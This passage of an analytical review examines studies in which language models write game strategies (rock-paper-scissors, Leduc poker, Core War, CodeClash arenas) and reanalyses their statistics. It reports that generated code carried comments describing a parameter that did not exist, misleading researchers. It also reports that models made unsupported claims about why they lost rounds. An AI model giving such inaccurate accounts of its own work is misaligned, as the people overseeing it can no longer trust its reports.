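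4. If the best response earns more than the mixture does against itself, add it to the set and start again. Otherwise stop.

In the modified rock-paper-scissors from Silva's test, paper wins 2 points from rock and the other wins are worth 1. The set of opponents might, for example, contain rock and paper so far.

| | Against rock | Against paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −2 |
| Paper | 2 | 0 |

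Paper earns more in both columns, so the equilibrium is to always play paper. The best response is scissors, which earns 1, so it joins the set. In the next cycle, the mixture plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Against it, rock earns *s* − 2*p*, paper earns 2*r* − *s* and scissors earns *p* − *r*. All three payoffs are zero when *r* and *p* are 1/4 and *s* is 1/2. No reply can then gain anything, so the process stops at the equilibrium of the full game.

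With PSRO, a model only has to write the three simple strategies, because the calculation in step 2 supplies the probabilities that Mistral v0.3 got wrong in Silva's test.

Repeated games have too many strategies to search them all in step 3. A strategy for two rounds of rock-paper-scissors needs one move for the first round and one for each of that round's nine possible outcomes. That allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies even without randomness, and three rounds allow more than 10⁴³. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey, presents PSRO as a framework for games of this size. PSRO uses an oracle, a procedure that searches for a good reply but can't guarantee the best one. The usual oracle trains a neural network over millions of games.

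Replying to the current mixture can also be an inefficient way to build a good set. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) instead compares candidate replies by how exploitable the whole set would be after adding each one. The paper reports lower exploitability in fewer cycles, but it used neural networks rather than programs.

### Checkers programs by a small model

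In *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (2025), Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues replaced the neural network with CodeLlama-7b, a small open model that writes code. They called the method LLM-PSRO and demonstrated it on checkers.

Each run began with three programs that the model wrote without information about opponents. In every round, each pair of programs played 1,000 games, and the researchers approximated the equilibrium from the results. They then built a "Mixture Bot", which used the equilibrium probabilities to pick one of the existing programs at random before each game. The model received the Mixture Bot's full code and wrote several candidates to beat it. The candidate with the highest win rate over 1,000 games joined the set.

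After five rounds, the three original programs made up 37.5% of the set of eight but held about a quarter of the equilibrium probability, averaged over 20 runs. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that the new programs were stronger.

The result shows that new programs tended to beat old ones, but not that the programs had become better at checkers. In the worked example, rock lost all its probability when paper joined the set and regained some when scissors joined, although rock itself never changed. Checkers programs can also form a circle in which each one beats the next. Testing whether the programs had improved at checkers would require opponents from outside the set, which the study did not include.

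### Revising a reply before adding it

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, the source of the programs compared earlier with direct play, Hennes and colleagues added outside opponents and let Gemini 2.5 Pro revise its replies. The model wrote the programs over 20 cycles. They compared three ways of producing each reply.

With no refinement, the model's first program joins the set. With a feedback loop, the program first plays the current mixture. If it loses on average, the model receives the score and tries again, and a new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher. The loop ends after ten revisions or as soon as the program stops losing, so it looks for an adequate reply rather than the best one. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, even a program that plays completely at random could pass, because its average result against any mixture is a tie.

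AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Google, continues searching after a program stops losing. It keeps several separate populations of programs and repeatedly uses a language model to modify existing ones, favouring those that score well against the mixture of opponents. This separation makes it less likely that one early success will dominate the search.

The model received either the opponents' source code or a summary of the code written by another model call. Source code contains every detail, but 20 programs can make a very long prompt, so some variants included only the five opponents with the highest equilibrium probabilities, or only those above a minimum probability.

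### Fourteen variants against 43 bots

The variants played 1,000-round matches against the 43 competition bots described earlier. The table shows results for eight of the fourteen variants on the same three measures as before. The aggregate score is the average return minus the worst loss.

| Refinement | Information about opponents | Average return | Worst loss | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
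| AlphaEvolve | Summary, all | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 25.2 ± 20.3 | 25.4 ± 21.6 |
| Feedback loop | Summary, all | 99.3 ± 29.9 | 31.6 ± 12.4 | 67.7 ± 21.4 |
| Feedback loop | Summary, top five | 140.9 ± 22.2 | 185.2 ± 98.5 | −44.3 ± 105.7 |
| Feedback loop | Code, all | 167.7 ± 20.4 | 83.2 ± 27.4 | 84.5 ± 26.1 |
| Feedback loop | Code, top five | 159.8 ± 7.7 | 37.7 ± 10.6 | 122.1 ± 9.8 |
| None | Summary, all | 130.2 ± 15.4 | 66.7 ± 25.9 | 63.5 ± 11.4 |
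| None | Code, all | 166.6 ± 26.1 | 220.9 ± 92.7 | −54.3 ± 118.7 |
| None | Nothing | 135.3 ± 10.2 | 614.2 ± 60.8 | −478.9 ± 70.2 |

The last row shows the clearest result. Without any information about its opponents, the model wrote programs that earned a respectable average return, but some bot beat them by 614 points on average. To win by that much, a bot has to predict about 74% of the moves correctly, if its wrong guesses split evenly between ties and losses. The programs were evidently good at finding patterns in other players' moves, but their own moves were easy to predict.

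Most other differences are less certain. The detailed results come from five runs per variant and only three for AlphaEvolve. The figures after ± appear to be standard errors, because some variants' best runs are too far above the mean for those figures to be standard deviations. Hennes and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the most effective oracle for low exploitability, but its worst loss is only 12.5 points smaller than that of the feedback loop with the code of five opponents. The standard error of that difference is about 23 points.

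AlphaEvolve earned a clearly lower average return. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs lose their probability in the mixture as the set improves, so a reply focused on the mixture gains little by exploiting weak opponents. Many of the competition bots are weak. A better search for replies to the mixture can therefore lower a program's score in a tournament against different opponents.

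Without refinement, summaries gave a higher aggregate score than code under all three ways of selecting opponents. With the feedback loop, code did better in two of the three. The researchers suggest that it is hard to respond to a lot of source code in one attempt. Showing only opponents above a minimum probability did badly in several cases, perhaps because the equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program. The model would then have seen only one opponent and written a program too closely fitted to that opponent. These explanations are plausible, but with errors as large as 118.7 points, none is well established.

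All fourteen variants had a higher average return and aggregate score than PSRO with a neural network, which had an average return of −108.9 and a worst loss of 423.2. Only the variant with no information about its opponents had a larger worst loss. PSRO's average return is easy to beat, because a player choosing moves at random would have averaged about zero. ContRM, an earlier method that learns by playing itself and reducing its regret over past choices, is a stronger comparison. Its aggregate score was 148.5, higher than any variant's average.

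### Thirty-two predictors and a vote

The best rock-paper-scissors program had an average return of 238.3, which would have placed it between second and third in the original competition. However, this was the highest result from 68 runs on the same 43 bots, while the human competitors entered without seeing such a ranking.

The program contains 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. Eight look for sequences of one to eight moves by the opponent and predict whatever usually came next. Eleven check whether the opponent repeats itself at intervals of 2 to 12 rounds. Others find the most frequent move, look for reactions to the program's own moves, or test for simple habits such as copying.

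After each round, the program multiplies every predictor's score by 0.985 and adds 1 if the prediction was right. A success therefore loses half its value after about 46 rounds. Each predictor then votes for a move with a weight equal to the fifth power of its score. In simplified form, with `BEATEN_BY` as in the earlier example:

```python
def choose(predictions, scores):
    votes = {"R": 0, "P": 0, "S": 0}
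    for name, move in predictions.items():
        votes[move] += scores[name] ** 5
    expected = max(votes, key=votes.get)
    return BEATEN_BY[expected]
```

A predictor that is always right approaches a score of 67, and one that is right a third of the time stays near 22. Raising the scores to the fifth power turns this ratio of 3 into a ratio of 243, so the perfect predictor outvotes the other 31 even if they are guessing and happen to agree. The program can therefore switch decisively once one predictor starts doing well.

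Six of the predictors base their predictions on what the opponent is likely to expect. The most elaborate finds which of five ways of modelling the opponent has worked best, then applies it to the program's own moves, on the assumption that the opponent models the program in the same way. If the result is rock, the opponent presumably expects rock and will play paper, so the predictor votes for paper, which the program would counter with scissors.

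This part has a bug. One of the five methods stores its records under the name of a move, but the code looks them up under a one-item list containing that name and finds nothing. Whenever that method has the best record, the predictor casts no vote. The program's comments describe this predictor as the most critical one, but the program still came first, presumably because the votes of the other 31 were enough.

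### Repeated Leduc poker

Leduc poker is a small card game that researchers often use to test strategies. Unlike rock-paper-scissors, it gives each player private information. The deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player puts 1 chip into the pot and receives a private card. After a round of betting with raises of 2 chips, the dealer turns over one public card, and a second round follows with raises of 4. A player who folds loses the chips they have put into the pot. If nobody folds, a private card that matches the public one wins, and otherwise the higher private card wins. A match lasts 100 hands, so a player can learn the opponent's habits.

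Hennes and colleagues tested their programs against three opponents. One played an approximate equilibrium of a single hand, computed with the CFR+ algorithm. The other two were AlwaysCall, which never folds or raises, and AlwaysFold, which folds whenever it faces a raise. The table gives average chips won per match over three runs.

| Player | Against equilibrium | Against AlwaysCall | Against AlwaysFold | Average return |
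|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |
| Feedback loop | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 43.8 |
| No refinement | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |

AlphaEvolve has the highest average return, 49.3 against 39.8 for the equilibrium strategy, but its worst loss is 4.4 chips, while the equilibrium strategy's is 0.0. AlphaEvolve's whole advantage in average return comes from its games against AlwaysCall. The equilibrium strategy, which never adapts, won more than AlphaEvolve did against AlwaysFold.

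The most a player can win from AlwaysFold is 1 chip per hand, or 100 per match, by raising at every opportunity. The best play against AlwaysCall is to raise whenever winning is more likely than losing. This earns 2.8 chips per hand on average with a King, 1.2 with a Queen and 0.4 with a Jack, or about 147 per match. AlphaEvolve's final mixtures won about three quarters of the possible winnings against AlwaysCall and less than half of those against AlwaysFold.

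An equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit opponents' mistakes, so the loss of 4.4 chips to one doesn't establish robustness, for which Hennes and colleagues treat it as evidence. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy but loses every round to one who always chooses paper. Likewise, a poker program that bluffs far too often could lose little to an equilibrium player but a great deal to an opponent who noticed. The pool contains no such opponent, so the programs' exploitability is unknown.

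### How readable the winning code is

Bachrach and colleagues call their programs fully readable, and Hennes and colleagues make interpretability a main argument for writing strategies as code. Neither group tested whether readers could predict the programs' moves or find their mistakes. The best individual poker program, which Hennes and colleagues print in full, provides evidence both for and against readability.

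The program estimates the expected winnings of each legal action from the strength of its hand and the opponent's past behaviour. Suppose it has a Jack and can raise before the public card appears. With no record of the opponent, it uses a default fold probability of 33% and does not raise, because its expected winnings are slightly higher that way. If the opponent has folded once in the same situation, the estimate rises to 50% and the program raises as a bluff. A reader can check this calculation by hand, which would be impossible with a neural network.

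The comments are less reliable. They describe a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the code contains no such parameter. A shorter version of the study by Hennes and colleagues reports finding "bravery" parameters in the generated code. If this refers to the same program, the comments misled the researchers who published it.

The program also miscalculates hand strength because it initially gives each rank the opponent could hold the same probability, ignoring how many cards of that rank remain. If the program has a King and the public card is a Queen, the remaining cards are two Jacks, a Queen and a King. Counting ties as half a win and before considering the bets, the program calculates a 50% chance of winning, but the correct figure is 62.5%.

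Reading the code reveals this mistake, but the test scores alone would have suggested a nearly perfect program. Its average return was 77.8 and its worst loss was 8.7. If that loss was to the equilibrium player, as in the other results, the program won about 242 of the roughly 247 chips available from the two simple opponents, although lucky deals may have helped.

Some of the confusion may have come from the prompt, whose rules describe forced bets of 1 and 2 chips but whose sample hands show each player putting in 1. Part of the program follows the incorrect rules, so a principal would have to check the instructions as well as the code.

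The method's final product is also a mixture of programs, so a principal who submits it has to read every program that might play. The RPS program alone is more than 300 lines long. The principal can inspect the code but can't rely on its comments.

### Other ways to choose the opponents

A simpler alternative to an equilibrium mixture is a Hall of Fame, a collection of past champions that new programs must play against. In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* (2026), a language model writes complete Python strategies and uses their tournament results against a changing Hall of Fame to write improved versions. The paper reports that the five models tested, each with several random seeds, consistently found cooperative strategies that outperformed standard algorithms based on reciprocity, the principle behind tit for tat. The models also wrote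 deceptive strategies that appeared harmless at first, then drew the opponent in, and finally exploited it.

Whether such deception raises a program's score depends on which opponents are in the Hall of Fame. In a 200-round prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, a program that cooperates for 190 rounds and then defects for ten scores 584 points, compared with 600 for cooperating throughout. Against an unconditional cooperator, the same program scores 620. Such deception would therefore raise scores against a Hall of Fame full of programs that are slow to retaliate.

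Another rule admits a program to the pool once it wins often enough. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), the model revises a program until it wins more than 60% of its games against the existing pool. A program is more likely to pass such a threshold by luck when it plays few games. A program evenly matched with its opponents has a 17% chance of winning more than six of ten games, and an 85% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts. With 100 games per attempt, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts falls to about 16%.

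*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem in a team game where players try to reach the enemy's flag. It replaces scores from a few games with more reliable evaluations and adds new champions to the pool of opponents. According to the paper, it also gives more weight to the opponents that are hardest for a program to beat, which directs the search towards the program's weaknesses. *COvolve* (2026) applies PSRO to a different kind of opponent. One side writes programs that act in an environment, and the other writes environments that are difficult for those programs.

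### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a growing set of opponents in Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. They used GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. Larger models brought no significant improvement in early tests.

The model first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones, with 1,000 steps per opponent. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program won or tied. But each evolved program, on average, beat or tied only 27.9% of them. The first figure would mislead a principal who can submit only one program, because achieving it requires picking the right program after learning which opponent it will face.

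During the search, the researchers kept a grid of programs, sorted by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used. A new program competed only with the program already in its cell. This let unusual programs survive even if they were weak, and some of their descendants could become strong. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

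The search then ran in rounds from 96 different starting programs. In each round, the model evolved a program to beat the champions of earlier rounds. Unlike in PSRO, nobody calculated an equilibrium, and the new program fought the earlier champions together in the same memory. Its opponents ranged from only the latest champion to all of them, up to ten.

Over the rounds, the champions beat or tied a growing share of unseen human-written programs. Kumar and colleagues show one of the best programs, which beat or tied 84.5% of them. Pitting programs against up to ten earlier champions instead of just the latest led to 77% fewer cycles in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

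Performance against unseen programs improved even when the new program faced only the latest champion, so the improvement didn't require a long list of opponents. However, every search, including those with one opponent, started with all the earlier champions as material for new programs. The experiment doesn't show what would happen without that material.

Champions from separate runs also became more alike in how well they did against each human-written program, though the trend was weak and visible only across many runs. Their source code stayed as varied as before. Two principals who used this method independently might therefore end up with programs that behave similarly, and comparing the source code wouldn't reveal it.

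## Codebases revised over many rounds of competition

In *Digital Red Queen*, a fixed search procedure decided which program to modify and which version to keep. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead left the whole job to the models, testing eight of them in 1,680 tournaments. Between matches, each model could study the results, change its code as it saw fit and test the changes.

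### Fifteen rounds of editing and competing

Two models compete in each tournament, and each has its own codebase, a folder of program files. A tournament lasts 15 rounds. In the edit phase of each round, each model works on its codebase by typing commands into a terminal, reading the output of each command before choosing the next. It has at most 30 turns and a budget of one dollar. In the competition phase, the two codebases play each other, usually 1,000 times, and the one that wins more games wins the round. The models take no part in the games, so the codebases count as submitted programs.

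Afterwards, both codebases receive the game logs, and the next round begins. A model keeps nothing from earlier rounds except what it wrote into its own files, and it can't read the opponent's code. The starting codebase contains the rules, software for running test games and a simple working program. The prompt suggests analysing the logs and testing changes, but doesn't require either. If only one codebase runs, its model wins the round.

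The eight models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder and xAI's Grok Code Fast. Each of the 28 pairs played ten tournaments in each of six games. In BattleSnake, snakes on a grid try to outlive each other. Halite is a contest for territory, RoboCode is a duel between tanks, and RobotRumble is a fight between teams of robots. The other two games, Core War and poker, require very different kinds of programming.

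### Core War

In Core War, the game used in *Digital Red Queen*, programs called warriors share a memory called the core, which is a ring of cells that each hold one instruction. A simulator places each warrior at a random position, and the warriors take turns executing one instruction. A warrior starts with one process, meaning one running sequence of instructions, and can start more. A process dies when it tries to execute an invalid instruction, and a warrior with no processes left loses. If both warriors survive until the time limit, the game is a draw.

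The classic warrior Dwarf, by A. K. Dewdney, has four instructions in Redcode, the game's own language:

```
start  add.ab  #4, bmb
       mov.i   bmb, @bmb
       jmp     start
bmb    dat     #0, #0
```

The last line is a bomb, which kills any process that tries to execute it. It also holds a number that starts at 0. The first line adds 4 to this number, the second copies the bomb to the cell that many places further on, and the third jumps back to the first. Dwarf therefore bombs every fourth cell. If the number of cells in the ring is a multiple of four, the bombs never land on Dwarf's working instructions. They will eventually hit any rival that stays in place and fills four neighbouring cells, but a rival of three cells or fewer can lie between two bombs.

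Other warriors copy themselves around the core, or search for the rival before they attack. The logs mostly record who won, not what happened during the fight, so they are of little help in choosing between these approaches.

### Poker

The poker arena uses the most popular form of the game, no-limit Texas Hold'em, and runs on software from Husky Hold'em Bench, a separate poker benchmark. Each player gets two private cards. The players bet once, then again after the dealer turns over three shared cards, after a fourth and after a fifth. A bet can be any amount up to all the player's chips, and the opponent must match it, raise it or fold. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot. The program that wins the most money wins the round.

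Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player with a worthless hand bets another 100. The player gains 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent matches the bet, so the bluff is profitable on average if the opponent folds more than half the time. A program that folds too easily will lose chips to any rival that exploits the habit. The habit is easy to detect from the logs, which record every bet and both players' private cards. At a real table, a player who folds normally keeps their cards hidden.

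### Ratings by arena

Yang and colleagues converted the tournament results into Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. On this scale, a model rated *d* points above its opponent should win a tournament with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

| Model | Overall | Core War | Poker | BattleSnake | Halite | RobotRumble | RoboCode |
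|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 | 1470 | 1408 | 1423 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 | 1339 | 1522 | 1293 | 1409 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 | 1357 | 1576 | 1309 | 1338 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 | 1253 | 1111 | 1361 | 1033 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 | 1369 | 1185 | 1092 | 1217 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 | 1115 | 1186 | 1044 | 1315 |
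| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 886 | 833 | 824 | 1016 | 1033 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 | 860 | 784 | 1057 | 890 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first overall, but its lead of only 29 points gives it just a 54% chance of beating GPT-5. It came first in 84% to 90% of repeated resamples of the results, depending on the method.

Which model leads also depends on the choice of arenas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is expected to beat GPT-5 in 93% of Core War tournaments, while GPT-5 is expected to win 88% of their poker tournaments. Over the five arenas other than Core War, GPT-5's average rating is 1432, compared with 1382 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For someone choosing a model for a particular game, results in the most similar arena are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking. GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example, as it came second in poker and last in Core War.

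Ratings for a single arena are uncertain by about 40 to 75 points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5, which placed fourth in poker, is clearly behind GPT-5 but not clearly different from the models in third and fifth.

Adding players makes the results less predictable. In 20 Core War tournaments with six models playing at once, the winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% in two-player matches. The six models ranked the same as in the two-player matches, except that GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast swapped places.

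### After a lost round

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. o3 won 65% of all its rounds and 26% of those that followed a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models can't reconsider a failing strategy or adapt to an opponent.

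These figures alone don't establish that, because losses mostly happen against strong opponents. A model could produce numbers close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's even if its chance of winning a round stayed fixed throughout each tournament, regardless of its losses. If it won 95% of rounds in 70% of its tournaments and 15% in the other 30%, it would win 71% of rounds overall, but only 25% of those after a single loss and 15% of those after five.

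The scoring also makes comebacks difficult. If no games are drawn, a program with a 55% chance of winning each game will win more than half of 1,000 games about 99.9% of the time. The loser has to close the whole gap to win a round, while the winner is also revising its program. A better test of adaptation would freeze the losing codebase in some tournaments and compare its later results with those of a codebase the model keeps revising.

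### What the models did between rounds

The records of the edit phase are more direct evidence. GPT-5 used them to judge whether each model had a basis for its changes, whether it made unsupported claims about why it had lost, and whether it tested the changes. Three of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand, and their majority verdict agreed with GPT-5's in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the question. But GPT-5 was also a contestant, so it judged its own work as well as its rivals'.

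The two Claude models based most of their changes on evidence from logs or tests. Every other model made changes without such evidence in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%. Many models read only the first lines of a log or calculated how often they had won, which doesn't explain why they lost.

In more than 17% of rounds overall, and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made an unsupported claim about why it had lost. Typically, a model read the beginning of one game and claimed to know the cause, although the decisive moment came later. These rates may be too high, because GPT-5 flagged slightly more claims than the human judges did. Yang and colleagues mistakenly call the rates conservative for the same reason. Models are also difficult to compare on this measure, because a model that writes little about its defeats has fewer chances to be wrong, and OpenAI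 hides most of o3's reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 20%. These figures overstate how often the models tested their changes, because rounds without changes to the main program also counted as tested.

The codebases also became untidy. The number of files grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never used 18 of them after the round in which it made them. One of its BattleSnake codebases ended with 52 files, including 13 whose names began with "analyze_". Most of these 13 did the same job on different logs. By contrast, o3 created fewer than five files per tournament.

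Surprisingly little of this shows up in the ratings. o3 rarely tested its changes and usually had no evidence for them, yet it came third, just behind two models that tested much more. The researchers found no correlation between success and the number of files edited, the size of the changes, the length of the model's written thoughts or the number of turns it took. Perhaps a good first program matters more than careful revision, or perhaps 15 rounds are too few for disorder to do much damage. Even if the program wins, a folder of 52 files is a problem for a principal who wants to inspect the code.

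The same model also wrote very different programs on different occasions. The researchers compared the text of ten BattleSnake programs that GPT-5 wrote in separate tournaments, using a scale on which identical texts score 1. The average similarity was 0.41 after the first round and 0.16 after the fifteenth. A rival who asks the same model for a program would therefore probably get different code. But the comparison didn't measure how the programs played, and programs with different code can play alike, as the champions in *Digital Red Queen* did.

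### Showing the models their opponent's code

In a separate test with three models, each player received a copy of the code that its opponent had used in the previous round. The arena was Core War according to the main text of *CodeClash*, but Halite according to the appendix. The results point to Halite. When opponents' code was hidden, GPT-5 won 66.8% of its rounds against the other two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 55.0%, which fits their ratings in Halite but not in Core War, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated far higher.

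| Model | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code | Rounds won with code disclosed | Change from hidden code, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 |

GPT-5 gained the most when code was disclosed, although it read its opponents' code least. This doesn't show that reading the code is unhelpful, because the three models played only one another, so when one won more rounds, the others had to win fewer. Disclosure also let each model read its opponent's code while exposing its own. GPT-5 may have gained from the few times it looked, or its rivals may have drawn wrong conclusions from what they read.

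The changes are also small compared with the likely effect of chance. Each model played 20 tournaments in this test. If GPT-5's 300 rounds had been independent, a win rate of about 67% would have a standard error of 3 points. But one side often won most of the rounds in a tournament, and if one side had won every round in each tournament, the standard error would be about 10 points. The true standard error is between these two figures, and comparing two such win rates adds to the uncertainty.

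The test shows at most that models don't automatically benefit from disclosed code. In *RevengeBench*, where the target program never changed, every model won more often when it had the real code. In this test, the disclosed code was already out of date when the next round started. An experimenter could separate the effects by disclosing only one side's code, then repeat this with more models and arenas.

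Core War would also have been an awkward choice for such a test, because models may have been able to read some of their opponents' code there anyway. The sample log that Yang and colleagues print for that arena includes a warrior's full code.

### Training a weak model to compete

Training might teach weak models the good habits they may lack. Zhang (2026), in *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, tried this in BattleSnake with a small open relative of the model that came last overall, Qwen3 Coder. The small model often broke its own program, for example by overwriting the whole file and losing the lines that start the program.

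Zhang trained several versions of the model to imitate recorded edit phases. One version learned from the model's own tournaments. Another learned from those of five stronger models, with extra weight on examples in which the model checked its code after changing it. For the remaining versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the reasoning in its own records so that every step included the latest observation, the goal and the next action, but left the commands unchanged. These versions differed in how many consecutive turns each training example contained.

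| Trained version | Opponent | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own tournaments | Untrained model | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Extra weight on checking | Untrained model | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Rewritten reasoning, 2 turns | Untrained model | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Rewritten reasoning, 4 turns | Untrained model | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Rewritten reasoning, 8 turns | Untrained model | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Rewritten reasoning, 6 turns | Untrained model | 9 | 3 | 1 |
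| Rewritten reasoning, 6 turns | Qwen3 Coder Plus | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewritten reasoning, 6 turns | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The six-turn version did best. It used 21.5% of its commands to check the results of earlier rounds, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model and 31.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhang concludes that the structured reasoning taught the model to base its changes on what had happened. More checking wasn't enough by itself, since the version trained to check its code lost to the untrained model.

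This evidence is weak because each row appears to come from a single tournament, in which the rounds depend on one another. The six-turn version may also have succeeded because it had more data: it learned from up to 430 examples, while the two-, four- and eight-turn versions learned from only about 150. It's hard to explain why the two- and eight-turn versions both failed so badly when the four-turn version worked, unless luck played a large part.

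The table also leaves out rounds in which all 1,000 games ended the same way, because this usually meant that a program had failed to run. Broken code was the small model's main weakness, so the scores exclude many of the failures that the training was supposed to fix. It is unclear how common these failures were at the start, because Zhang reports in one place that about 40% of programs were valid and in another that about 40% were invalid.

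### Models against programs by people

Rating models against each other shows which one writes better programs, but not whether any of the programs are good. The same is true of LLM Skirmish, a similar contest in which somewhat newer models write scripts for a real-time strategy game. Claude Opus 4.5 came first, winning 85 of 100 matches.

Yang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the eight models in the RobotRumble arena, against an outside program called gigachad, by the user entropicdrifter. At the end of October 2025, gigachad was the highest-ranked program with public code on the game's website. Over ten tournaments, Claude could revise its program before every round, while gigachad never changed. Claude lost all 150 rounds and won none of the 37,500 games.

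This result is the basis for the statement in the *CodeClash* summary that top models lose every round against expert human programmers. It is striking, but it concerns one model, one program and one arena, and *CodeClash* acknowledges that the sample is limited.

They also built two ladders of human-written programs, one with 58 from RobotRumble's public leaderboard and the other with 264 Core War warriors from an online archive. They ranked the programs on each ladder by having every pair play each other. A model starts with a copy of the weakest program's code and faces the others in order of strength, revising its code and playing for seven rounds against each. According to the appendix, it moves up if it wins at least three of the seven rounds, including the last. The appendix describes this as stricter than a majority, although three out of seven is less than half. The model's score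 is the rank of the strongest program it beat in its best attempt.

The appendix lists three models' scores on each ladder: 205, 260 and 233 for Core War, and 43, 57 and 54 for RobotRumble. According to the appendix, the ladders rank programs from weakest to strongest, so a score of 57 out of 58 would mean that a model beat the second-best program. The researchers described a rise from 260 to 262 with different editing software as slightly better, which is consistent with higher scores being better.

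However, this reading is hard to reconcile with the other results. The appendix names the three models in the order Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the scores follow that order, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst of the three, although it was by far the strongest of the eight models in Core War. GPT-5 Mini, the weakest of the eight, got past almost all of the human warriors. Yet the researchers describe the ladder results as broadly consistent with the main ratings.

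The numbers make more sense if rank 1 is the strongest program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then have climbed from 264th place to 205th in Core War and from 58th to 43rd in RobotRumble, further than the other two models on both ladders. GPT-5 Mini would have beaten only the five weakest warriors and the two weakest robot programs. This reading would fit both the main ratings and the defeat by gigachad.

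The printed scores are therefore probably ranks counted down from the strongest program, contrary to the written description. If so, 57 out of 58 is a very poor result, and even the best of the three models beat only about a quarter of the human programs on either ladder. The researchers have published the full ranked lists, so anyone can check the direction of the ranking. Until someone does, the ladder scores shouldn't count as evidence that these models come close to expert programmers.

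## Bidding programs for a delivery market, against students' programs

A much larger comparison with human programmers than the one in *CodeClash* appeared in November 2025. Researchers who had helped to run a postgraduate course on intelligent agents at EPFL, a Swiss university, entered 40 programs written by language models in tournaments against 12 written by students. The students had written theirs for the course in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. The game was a course assignment called the Auction, Pickup, and Delivery Problem, in which companies compete for transport jobs and then carry them out.

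### Bidding below cost

Two companies play each match on a simplified road network. Each has two vehicles, which differ in capacity, cost per kilometre and starting city. An auction house offers 50 tasks, one at a time, each a load to carry from one city to another. Each company names a price without knowing the other's. The lower bid wins, and the auction house pays the winner what it bid. A company's profit is the sum of these payments minus the cost of driving.

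The marginal cost of a task is the amount it adds to the cost of the company's cheapest delivery plan. This amount depends on which tasks the company has already won, so bidding below marginal cost can be worthwhile.

Suppose two companies each have a vehicle in city A that costs 1 per kilometre. City B is 100 km away, and city C is 20 km beyond B on the same road. The first task is to carry a load from A to B, so its marginal cost is 100 for both companies. One company always bids its marginal cost. The other bids 90 and wins, at an apparent loss of 10. The next task is to carry a load from A to C. The winner's vehicle is already going to B and has room for both loads, so its marginal cost is only 20. The rival has to drive the whole way and bids 120. The winner can therefore bid 115 and win again. It receives 205 in total, pays 120 for driving and makes a profit of 85.

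If no second task fits the route, the company loses 10. If a task like this one appears with probability *p*, the expected profit is 95*p* − 10, so the low bid is profitable on average when *p* is above about 11%. When *p* is one half, the company could bid as little as 52.50 for the first task and still break even on average.

A company that always bids its marginal cost makes no profit, because the marginal costs of its tasks add up to the cost of its whole plan. To make one, it has to bid more when its rival's costs are higher. It also needs a good route planner, since a marginal cost is the difference between the costs of two plans. Finding the cheapest plan is hard, and each program has limited time to bid.

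### The field

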